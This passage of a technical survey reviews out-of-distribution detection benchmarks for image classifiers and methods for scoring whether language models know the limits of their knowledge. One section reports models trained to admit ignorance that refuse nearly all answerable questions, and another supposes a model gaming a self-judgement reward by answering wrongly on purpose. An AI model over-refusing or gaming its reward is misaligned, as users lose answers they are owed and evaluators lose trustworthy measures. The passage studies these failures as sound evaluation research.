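Ordinary scores can fail even on these inputs, which weakens the objection. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on slides of colon tissue. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides, the softmax score accepted 3% of chest X-rays, but 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of texture photographs. When the familiar data were satellite photographs, it accepted 41% of images of unseen types of land and 50% of images from other domains, so the very different images were harder to detect.

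A separate filter solves most of this problem. An unchanged DINOv2 network first rejects images from other domains, and a score from the trained classifier then checks the rest. Average FPR95 on images from other domains fell from 26% to 2.5% with a nearest-neighbour score in the second step, while performance on unseen classes stayed the same. The filter is set to accept 99% of the training images, so it adds false alarms on about 1% of familiar inputs.

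The filter works less well when the familiar images are varied. For a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, the combined system accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Setting the filter to accept 98% of training images instead of 99% lowered this to 27.9%.

The objection therefore holds when designers can add a pretrained filter. It doesn't show that the classifier's own uncertainty can identify unfamiliar inputs, and the filter doesn't help the doctor whose patient has a skin condition missing from the training data.

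### Whether to flag likely errors instead

Users often care more about whether the answer is right than about where the input came from. By that standard, some of the failures that Li and colleagues report are correct decisions, such as accepting a pair of captions that BART labels correctly. Flagging a familiar image that the classifier is likely to mislabel is also useful, even though OOD detection counts it as a false alarm.

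However, changing the aim doesn't fix the confident mistakes. A cat-and-dog classifier that labels an airplane "dog" with 95% confidence makes an error that its label uncertainty doesn't warn of. Confident labels for the striped textures are the same kind of error, since by the test's definition none of ImageNet's labels is correct for them.

A system can try to catch both kinds of error by using two scores. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested this on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One detector checked whether a recording resembled the training data, using a threshold set from familiar recordings alone. A second check used softmax probabilities, adjusted on familiar recordings to match how often the classifier was right. Using both checks gave more accurate answers than using either alone, on familiar recordings and on a mixture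 of familiar and unfamiliar ones.

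## How the choice of test data changes the result

A published AUROC or FPR95 measures how well a detector performs on particular collections of images. The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose, and some of the images commonly used as unfamiliar examples are actually familiar.

### How a standard test is assembled

Researchers train a classifier on one dataset. For the familiar test set, they hold back images from the same source, and for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, they pick several other collections. They compute one AUROC and one FPR95 for each pairing of the familiar set with an OOD collection.

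Many papers follow the protocol that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The table shows two of its tests.

| | CIFAR-10 test | ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Familiar test images | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Near-OOD collections | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD collections | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | iNaturalist plants, textures, OpenImage-O |
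| Familiar images for tuning | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Unfamiliar images for tuning | 1,000 from TinyImageNet | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

The tuning images come from classes that don't appear in the test. Papers usually report the average AUROC for each group of test collections. Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections for CIFAR-10 by content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its collections by how hard their images were for existing detectors to identify. Near-OOD images for ImageNet are therefore harder to detect because of how the groups were defined.

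### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar collections

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the collections commonly used with ImageNet. Objects from ImageNet's own classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Some of this overlap is between class labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images the familiar object is incidental, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky.

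The "striped" textures that Li and colleagues used as an example of misplaced confidence often show zebras. Zebras are an ImageNet class, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

Contamination, where supposedly unfamiliar test images contain familiar objects, penalises good classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker network labelled the photograph "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as correctly detecting an unfamiliar image.

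If the contaminated images look like ordinary familiar ones, a detector that catches every truly unfamiliar image will still accept 95% of the contaminated ones at the usual threshold. On SSB-hard, its FPR95 would be 0.95 × 41.6%, or about 40%, and its joint probability J would be only 0.57. SSB-hard remains one of the two near-OOD collections in OpenOOD's ImageNet test.

Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, FPR95 fell by 33 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score and 26 for the softmax score.

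NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a replacement test set meant to contain no objects from ImageNet's classes. Its creators inspected every image themselves and dropped the doubtful ones, leaving 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose varied and difficult classes because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be given. Results on NINCO are therefore useful for comparing detectors, but they don't predict the detection rate in deployment.

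### New classes and new styles

Collections of unfamiliar images usually differ from the training data in more than the classes they contain. Photographs from another source may have different framing or lighting, and a detector can do well by responding to those differences instead of to the new objects.

To reduce this problem, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, which Li and colleagues used to measure irreducible error. Its 31,807 images come from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's thousand classes, so both sets went through the same collection process. Yang and colleagues left out classes that include a familiar class ("frozen dessert" includes "ice cream") or that people confuse with one (viola and violin).

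The study tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table shows how far three of the scores beat the softmax baseline, in percentage points of AUROC. ASH prunes and rescales a network's features before computing a score.

| Score | Gain on OpenImage-O | Gain on ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| ViM | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| ASH | 5.5 | −0.3 |

The two collections also contain different objects, so this comparison alone can't show that style explains the lost gains. A more direct test paired ImageNet-OOD photographs with sketches of familiar objects. A detector of new classes should be less certain about the photograph in each pair, but ViM ranked the pairs correctly only 32% of the time and softmax 46%. The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier was still 98% confident in the right label, but ViM went from rating the image more familiar than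 99% of ImageNet-OOD images to more familiar than only 62%.

Even when the networks had random weights, the detectors tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones. Such a network has learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar to it than any other. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors performed at about chance with these networks. The scores evidently depend partly on the image and the architecture, regardless of what the network has learned.

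### Settings tuned on the test's own unfamiliar images

ODIN's designers tuned their detector on images from the test collections. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this kind of tuning inflates results. They fitted each detector twice, once with images from the collection under test and once with images from only the other collections. The familiar images and the test images were the same both times. The table gives average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

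| What they fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, other collections | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| One weight per feature | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Fitting a weight for every feature appears to add almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but it subtracts six on a collection the detector hasn't seen. Testing on fresh images from the same collection doesn't reveal this, because the detector has learned to recognise the collection rather than memorising individual images.

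Geometry explains the size of the loss. Suppose the average features of an unfamiliar collection are a distance d from those of familiar images, measured in standard deviations. A linear score fitted to that collection points straight at it and separates the two groups by d. A score fitted to other collections points in a direction at an angle θ to the right one, so it separates them by only d cos θ. The loss is

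d(1 − cos θ)

With d = 2, as in the two-Gaussian example, the fitted score has an AUROC of 0.92. On a new collection, the AUROC drops to 0.90 if cos θ is 0.9 and to 0.71 if cos θ is 0.4.

Lee and Kang found average cosines close to both values, 0.91 for scores that use an image's distances to the classes without knowing which distance belongs to which class, and 0.42 for scores that also use the identity of each class. The lower value makes sense because a score that flags images unusually close to the dog class may work well on foxes but be useless on tractors. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

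Some tuning is harmless. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant using OpenOOD's separate tuning images, the inflation was within 0.02 points of zero on both benchmarks.

### Rankings that change between datasets

Even with clean data and no tuning on the test data, the best detector on one dataset may be a poor choice on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared three popular methods (the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score) on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and no method beat another on all 16. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs. With a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on only three, probably because estimating its covariance matrix takes many examples.

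They also drew two sets of points on a plane to show that neither kind of score is better in general. In the first set, the unfamiliar points were far from both the class boundary and the familiar points. The distance score had an AUROC of 100% and the softmax score had 0%. In the second set, the unfamiliar points were near the boundary and close to a few stray familiar points. The softmax score had an AUROC of 100% and the distance score had 32.5%.

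Zhang and colleagues found the same instability among nearly 40 methods. ASH had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 95.7%, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 78.5%, well below softmax at 90.7%. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours was the best of the methods that need no retraining, at 90.6%, but on ImageNet it was five points below softmax. The best detector also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and no detector was best for every recipe.

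### Predicting the ranking from the network's features

If rankings vary for a reason, a designer might be able to predict which detector will suit a given network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Using four image datasets, they trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, in three ways, fine-tuned a vision transformer, and compared 22 detection scores. They sorted the unfamiliar collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. For each setting, they used statistical tests to identify the scores that were indistinguishable from the best one.

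For VGG-13, the scores most often in the winning group were energy and the maximum logit on near shifts, and scores based on the geometry of the features on far shifts. For the transformer, no family of scores dominated on near shifts, and several of the winners on mid and far shifts measure how badly the main feature directions reconstruct an image.

The researchers described each network by eight measurements of neural collapse, such as how tightly each class clusters and how closely the last layer's weights line up with the class averages. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of the 22 scores. The correlation between differences in measurements and differences in rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the type of network and training. It remained significant after they controlled for performance on familiar images, but it doesn't establish that collapse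 causes the rankings.

They then trained a predictor on the VGG-13 networks to turn the eight measurements into a shortlist of about eight scores, and applied it to a different architecture, ResNet-18. The predictor used no unfamiliar images for the new networks. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 scores than the strongest single fixed score did. The gap was 55% smaller on near shifts, 75% smaller on mid shifts and 80% smaller on far shifts.

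That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because it sets the best of eight shortlisted scores against a single fixed score. Against random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was about 36% on near and mid shifts and 65% on far ones. A designer would still have to choose among the eight. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones, so for now the method seems to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

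### ImageNet results from 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new test collection and reported some of that year's strongest figures. The table shows its results for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer that labels 91.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The values of J follow from FPR95.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 | J at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
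| iNaturalist plants | 99.8% | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| OpenImage-O | 98.8% | 5.8% | 0.89 |
| Textures | 94.1% | 21.2% | 0.75 |
| NINCO | 96.7% | 16.9% | 0.79 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 96.2% | 18.8% | 0.77 |
| SSB-hard | 92.7% | 33.1% | 0.64 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% | 0.33 |

EVA02-L averages 94.7% AUROC on OpenOOD's two near-OOD collections. The best score on an ordinary ResNet-50 in 2023 was 78.2%. The improvement is real, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Rozumnyi and colleagues report whichever of 21 detectors did best on each collection, a choice that nobody can make before deployment. EVA02-L had also been trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, from which SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their classes, so the network had probably already learned those classes even though they are new to its final classifier.

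EVA02-L's FPR95 of 33% on SSB-hard is lower than the 40% that a perfect detector should get if the contaminated images look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. EVA02-L must therefore have flagged many images that contain familiar objects. It may have learned finer distinctions from ImageNet-21K, such as between a rainbow lorikeet and lorikeets in general. The benchmark counts these flags as successes, although they are false alarms by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition.

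Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder because all 655 of its images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where they had the wrong label. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators kept an image only if they could name what it showed and that class was not among ImageNet's thousand. People had already mistaken these images for familiar ones, so the collection is an extreme case of near-OOD input.

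The lowest FPR95 on it, 51%, came from vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list about 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and flagged images that matched those names better than the names of the familiar classes. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar classes instead, the best model's FPR95 fell to 6%. The features were good enough to separate most of the unfamiliar images, but the detector lacked information about which classes to look for, much as in the earlier comparisons with oracles.

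The ranking of vision-language detectors also depends on the test collection. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% for its detector on Textures, higher than EVA02-L's, but 84.2% on NINCO, where EVA02-L scores much higher.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026) aimed for robustness instead. Their detector, *TriScore*, combines energy, an estimate of how close the features are to a class boundary, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. They set it up using only familiar images. Its AUROC on the standard OpenOOD collections was 82.7%, averaged over four widely used networks. Seven of the 15 existing detectors they tested did better, and the best reached 87.1%.

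Gursoy and Mansard also tested ImageNet photographs with small alterations designed to make the classifier fail. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, but this was only 62% to 72%, and the runner-up was always within two points. ViM and nearest neighbours, which beat TriScore on the standard collections, lost 26 to 28 points on the altered images, compared with 17 for TriScore. They report that TriScore doesn't withstand alterations that target the detector as well as the classifier.

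### What to fix before testing

Test designers first have to decide what the detector should flag. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the maximum logit beat softmax by 0.7 points at detecting new classes, but softmax won by 2.8 points when the goal was to flag every image the classifier got wrong. In the "full-spectrum" version of OpenOOD, the detector should accept altered images of familiar classes, and Zhang and colleagues found this version significantly harder for all current methods. Someone then has to check the unfamiliar images one by one against the chosen goal, because class names don't show everything in the images. A class named for stripes, for example, can include photos of zebras, which the classifier already knows.

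Researchers should choose the detector, its settings and its threshold before they see the test collections. Any unfamiliar images they use for tuning should come from a collection not used in the test. OpenOOD's ImageNet protocol doesn't fully meet this standard, since its tuning images and one of its test sets both come from OpenImage-O. Researchers should also report the network's pretraining data so that readers can tell which test classes were new to it.

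Comparisons also need to use the same averaging method. Gursoy and Mansard first average within the near and far groups, while Lee and Kang give every collection equal weight. Lee and Kang note that switching between the two methods changes CIFAR-100 AUROC by more than one point. Collections must also be large enough to detect the differences a paper reports. Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655 images, which gives a 95% margin of error on FPR95 of up to 3.9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a detector fails badly, but not to reliably separate two detectors whose results are one point apart.

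## Defining and scoring knowledge boundaries in language models

The training set of a cat-and-dog classifier is small enough to inspect, so it is fairly clear which inputs are unfamiliar. A language model learns from much of the internet, and even a complete list of its training text wouldn't be enough to identify unfamiliar inputs, because a question's resemblance to that text doesn't reliably predict whether the model can answer it. For example, the model may not know who was mayor of a small town in 1974, even though the question looks like millions of other sentences. Yet it may correctly add two random eight-digit numbers that have probably never appeared together.

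Training on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model can use it, either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, cite evidence that LLaMA 2 tended to answer with information from around 2019, even though its training data ran to 2022. Researchers therefore usually count a fact as inside the boundary if the model answers questions about it correctly. For language models, detecting errors largely replaces detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the two were separate tasks for classifiers.

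### Four kinds of knowledge

Li, Zhao and colleagues represent a piece of knowledge by the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. The model passes a pair if it gives the correct answer a to question q with a probability above a chosen level ε:

P(a | q) > ε

Testers can try only some of the possible wordings, so the definitions distinguish the wordings tried from all those that exist.

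| Kind of knowledge | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known under every wording tried | Every pair tried passes | The model denies that the earth is flat, even after reading misinformation |
| Known under some wordings only | At least one possible pair passes, but at least one pair tried fails | After the misinformation, the model agrees that the earth is flat, unless the prompt tells it to think step by step |
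| Unknown to this model | No possible pair passes, although people know the answer | The model names Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 US election |
| Unknown to everyone | No question-and-answer pair exists | The model gives a date for Neil Armstrong's landing on Mars |

These kinds of knowledge define three nested boundaries. The outward boundary contains only the first row. The parametric boundary adds the second row, so it contains everything stored in the model's parameters. The universal boundary adds the third row and contains everything people know.

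A fact is inside the parametric boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording of the question. Repeated failures can't prove that a fact is outside the boundary, because an untried wording might succeed, so in practice "unknown" means that the model failed on every wording tested.

The Armstrong example doesn't fit the definition well. People know that Armstrong never went to Mars, so the question has a correct response, which is to reject the premise. Whether life exists in another galaxy would be a better example. The difference affects scoring, because a model should correct a false premise but admit ignorance on an open question.

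### Sorting questions into known and unknown

The most direct way to sort questions is to ask each one several times. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* for LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images. They started with InfoSeek, whose questions require knowledge beyond what the picture shows, and used a stronger model to remove unclear pictures, imprecise answers and questions that needed only simple perception. Wrong answers to the remaining questions should mostly reflect missing knowledge.

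A question counted as known if at least seven of the model's ten sampled answers were right. The final set was about 60% known and 40% unknown. Chance affects the labels near the cut-off. For example, a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right on each try would be labelled known about 38% of the time.

In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) sort questions into "mastered", "confused" and "missing" instead of using a single cut-off. They ask the model to assign each question to a category based on how often its sampled answers are right and how uncertain it is about them.

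Other researchers write questions that no model should be able to answer. KUQ (short for "known-unknown questions"), SelfAware and the Infeasible Benchmark each combine such questions with answerable ones for comparison. These collections need no sampling and work for any model, but they test something narrower, because the wording of a question about the distant future or the meaning of life can reveal that it has no settled answer. A model that has learned to recognise such wording may still invent an answer when asked for a fact it doesn't know, such as the name of a small-town mayor.

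A fixed collection also can't adapt to the model under test. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, automated the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A question-writing model, GLM-4-9B, puts questions to a smaller target model. After each response, the program computes the entropy of the target model's word probabilities. The reward is the size of the change from the previous response:

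reward = |previous entropy − current entropy|

The program mostly chooses the kind of question with the highest expected reward, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. Wang and Lu expect entropy to change sharply near the boundary, so large changes should lead the search there.

Across more than 2,000 responses, entropies clustered in two groups. Wang and Lu label a question as within the boundary if its entropy is at most 40 and beyond it if its entropy is at least 170. About 20% of questions fell in between. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" had an entropy of 27, and "Are there limits to human creativity?" had 211. Questions picked at random from a popular science book didn't bring average entropy below 40 within 50 rounds. The automated search did, though more slowly than human experts.

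These labels measure confidence rather than correctness, so a confidently wrong answer counts as known. Entropy can also be high when the model has the relevant knowledge. For example, one question labelled as beyond the boundary is about the challenges telemedicine might face, and a well-informed model could begin a good answer in many ways. Longer answers probably also get higher scores. The entropy of one choice among 100,000 words is at most 11.5, so a value of 200 must be a total over many words. Open-ended questions tend to get long answers and would have high totals for that reason alone.

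### Counting correct self-judgements

Once the questions are ready, a tester has to compare what the model knows with what it claims to know. *AwarenessBench*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses 453 expert-level questions from two difficult collections, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the same question and says whether it can solve it, "yes" or "no". The separation keeps the model from basing its judgement on the answer it has just written. The score is

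(right answers judged "yes" + wrong answers judged "no") / all questions

The benchmark lists a random baseline of 20.2%, which is puzzling because, under this formula, a model that chose "yes" or "no" at random would be right half the time, whatever its accuracy.

The published totals for "self-awareness" average this score with three others, including one for whether a model recognises its own writing, so they can't show which model best recognises the limits of its knowledge. The totals range from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 56.3. The comparison with people is even less informative. The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, but the researchers gave every human participant an automatic 100% for recognising their own writing, and the human test of knowledge boundaries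 had only 15 questions.

Song and colleagues use a similar measure, the truthful rate, which adds the share of questions the model answers correctly to the share it rightly refuses because they are unknown. Without instructions about refusing, the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, answered 45.8% of questions correctly and rightly refused 1.8%, for a truthful rate of 47.6%. Unknown questions made up 40% of the test, so the model refused fewer than one in twenty of them. Instructing it to admit ignorance and giving it two examples raised the truthful rate to 57.9%.

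### A high score without self-knowledge

Both measures reward a model for knowing more, even if it can't tell what it knows. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right, Y the share of its right answers that it judges "yes", and N the share of its wrong answers that it judges "no". The AwarenessBench score is then

aY + (1 − a)N

A model that is right 90% of the time and always says "yes" has Y = 1 and N = 0, so it scores 0.90. Another model is right half the time and judges itself correctly 85% of the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong. It scores only 0.85, although it is the only one of the two whose judgements help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets everything wrong and always says "no" scores 1.

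Multiplying Y by N solves this problem. The product is analogous to the joint probability J, but it uses wrong answers in place of unfamiliar inputs. It is 0 for the model that always says "yes" and 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, for the other model.

The problem also appears in real results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's claim about knowing the answer matched whether it answered correctly, which equals the AwarenessBench score. Y, N and their product follow from the published rates.

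| Model | Right answers | Correct self-judgements | Y | N | Y × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95.3% | 23.1% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 11.5% | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 47.5% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 62.7% | 23.3% | 84.6% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA training | 51.2% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 0.48 |

Among the three commercial models, the product reverses the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash has the most correct self-judgements but answers "no" for only about one in nine of the questions it gets wrong, compared with almost half for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the fewest correct self-judgements. All three would have judged themselves correctly more often by answering "yes" every time, since their share of correct self-judgements would then have equalled their accuracy.

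The product is less practical for accurate models, because they make few errors from which to estimate N. On a 1,000-question test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get about 68 wrong, and the 95% margin of error on its N would be about 12 percentage points.

ESMA is a training method that makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and moves the original towards the copies that score best. A copy gets one point for a right answer and another for correctly judging whether it knows the answer. Park and colleagues include the first point because a model rewarded only for self-judgement could learn to give wrong answers and then say it doesn't know.

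A model could also score well by saying "no" whenever a question looks difficult. To test for this, Park and colleagues taught models invented facts before ESMA training, which used only ordinary trivia. The models still got better at judging whether they knew the invented facts, which suggests that they had learned to do more than recognise difficult topics.

Another remedy is to average the rates for known and unknown questions instead of multiplying them, as Wang and Lu do. On KUQ, asking a model to state its confidence in words gave rates of 95.5% for answerable questions and 15.9% for unanswerable ones, while a threshold on entropy gave 61.4% and 78.2%. The two methods average 56% and 70%, and their products are 0.15 and 0.48. Averaging removes the advantage of an easy test, but a model that always claims to know still gets 50%.

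### Models that refuse too much

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it refuse answerable questions too. Chen and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on SelfAware and encouraged them to say when an answer was unknown. A version trained with an earlier method, Know What, correctly refused 98.16% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused 97.95% of the answerable ones. Multiplying the share of answerable questions it attempted by the share of unanswerable ones it refused gives only 0.02.

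The model trained with Chen and colleagues' own method attempted 63.37% of the answerable questions, and its refusals of unanswerable ones rose by 12.21% compared with the original model. The test counts any attempt at an answerable question as a success, even if the answer is wrong, so the 63.37% measures willingness to answer rather than knowledge.

Song and colleagues saw the same trade-off in LLaVA-1.5. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct answers on known questions and refusals on unknown ones. In the test with instructions, the smaller model's correct refusals rose from 12.4% to 36.8% of all questions, but its correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The truthful rate counts both, so its rise from 57.9% to 64.4% doesn't show that the model lost more than a third of its correct answers. In the larger, 13-billion-parameter model, the loss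 of correct answers outweighed the gain in correct refusals, and the truthful rate fell from 69.4% to 67.3%.

Training on pairs of good and bad responses worked better. For a known question, the pair contrasts the right answer with a refusal, so the model also learns when not to refuse. One such method, CPO, raised the smaller model's truthful rate to 67.3%, while its share of correct answers fell only to 42.8%.

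A test that contains only unknown questions can't detect over-refusal. On blurred photographs and specialist medical images, Song and colleagues counted only refusals as truthful. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 95.6% on the photographs, but a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

### Separating self-knowledge from the readiness to say "yes"

The product Y × N depends on how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but also on how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Suppose the model's internal confidence follows one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones, with the same spread, and the model says "yes" above some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

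d' = z(Y) − z(1 − N)

where z turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For GPT 5.2, this is z(0.953) − z(0.769) = 0.94. Moving the threshold changes Y and N but not d'. As in the earlier example with two normal distributions, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, so the highest product each model could reach follows from its d'.

| Model | d' | Y × N | Highest possible Y × N |
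|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA training | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguish right from wrong answers about equally well, but Claude's product is nearly twice as high because it answers "no" more readily. An operator could therefore raise GPT 5.2's product by making it more cautious, without improving its self-knowledge. However, no threshold would raise the product above 0.5 for any of these models, and a model whose "yes" and "no" answers carry no information can reach 0.25.

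### Separating self-knowledge from knowledge

Even this d' partly measures how easy the questions are. In a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, the model's answer depends on which side of a boundary the evidence falls, and its confidence is higher the further the evidence is from that boundary. If the task is easy, most right answers are far from the boundary and the few wrong ones are close to it, so confidence separates them well. If the task is hard, right and wrong answers are both close to the boundary, so confidence separates them less well.

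Suppose the model uses its evidence perfectly. If the evidence for positive and negative reviews is 3 standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If they are only 1 standard deviation apart, this falls to 66% because the model has less evidence to go on, even though it is just as good at judging its answers.

A measure called meta-d' corrects for this in two-choice tasks. The distance between the two kinds of evidence in the task is called d'. Meta-d' is the d' that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the system judged its own answers perfectly. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a ratio below 1 means confidence is less informative than the evidence allows. A ratio above 1 means confidence draws on information the answer didn't use.

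In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, on at least 10,000 items per task. The AUROC in the table measures how well these ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

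| Model and task | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5's AUROC is much lower on the second task, but its M-ratio is almost the same, so the harder task explains the drop. The two measures rank the models in the last two rows differently. DeepSeek has the higher AUROC because its task was easier, but Mistral has the higher M-ratio because it makes better use of the evidence it has. Across all models and tasks, the M-ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

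### Corrections to the 2026 results

The M-ratio is harder to justify for ordinary questions, which have no fixed pair of answers. The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), published in March, applied it to 224,000 answers that four small models gave to factual questions. It reported that the M-ratio and AUROC ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

Cacioli (2026), the paper's author, has since withdrawn that analysis. With open questions, the only data are whether each answer was right and how confident the model was. Both meta-d' and the d' meant to correct it are computed from the same table of those two variables, so their ratio is always close to 1. The remaining differences reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean also warn that the method's assumptions may fail outside two-choice tasks. They note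 recent doubts about whether the M-ratio is fully independent of task difficulty even in two-choice tasks.

Cacioli's replacement measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether it is right:

mutual information between correctness and confidence / entropy of correctness

This measure is 0 for the model that always says "yes" and 0.39 for the one that is right half the time and judges itself correctly 85% of the time. It does not assume normal distributions or require a fixed pair of answers.

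The July 2026 revision also fixed the grading. The automatic grader had often rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence, and it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral-7B's measured accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and moved its confidence from most informative to third most informative among the four models. These are the corrected results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

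| Model | Accuracy | Information in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 58.4% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.15 |

An earlier version had found that more accurate models had less informative confidence. After the correction, the pattern was weaker on TriviaQA and absent on a second set of questions. With only four models, neither result is strong evidence about language models in general. The measure did correctly rank the four models by how much accuracy they would gain from withholding their least confident answers.

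Cacioli warns that some grading errors remain. Every score that compares a model's claims with its answers depends on the same grading. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong, a model that correctly said it knew the answer looks overconfident.

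## How language models signal missing knowledge, and when they are confidently wrong

Researchers can get an uncertainty score from a language model by asking it whether it knows an answer. They also compute scores from the probabilities of its words, its repeated answers to the same question, the answers of other models, and its internal calculations. The hardest cases for all of these scores are questions that the model answers wrongly with full confidence.

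### Probabilities of the words

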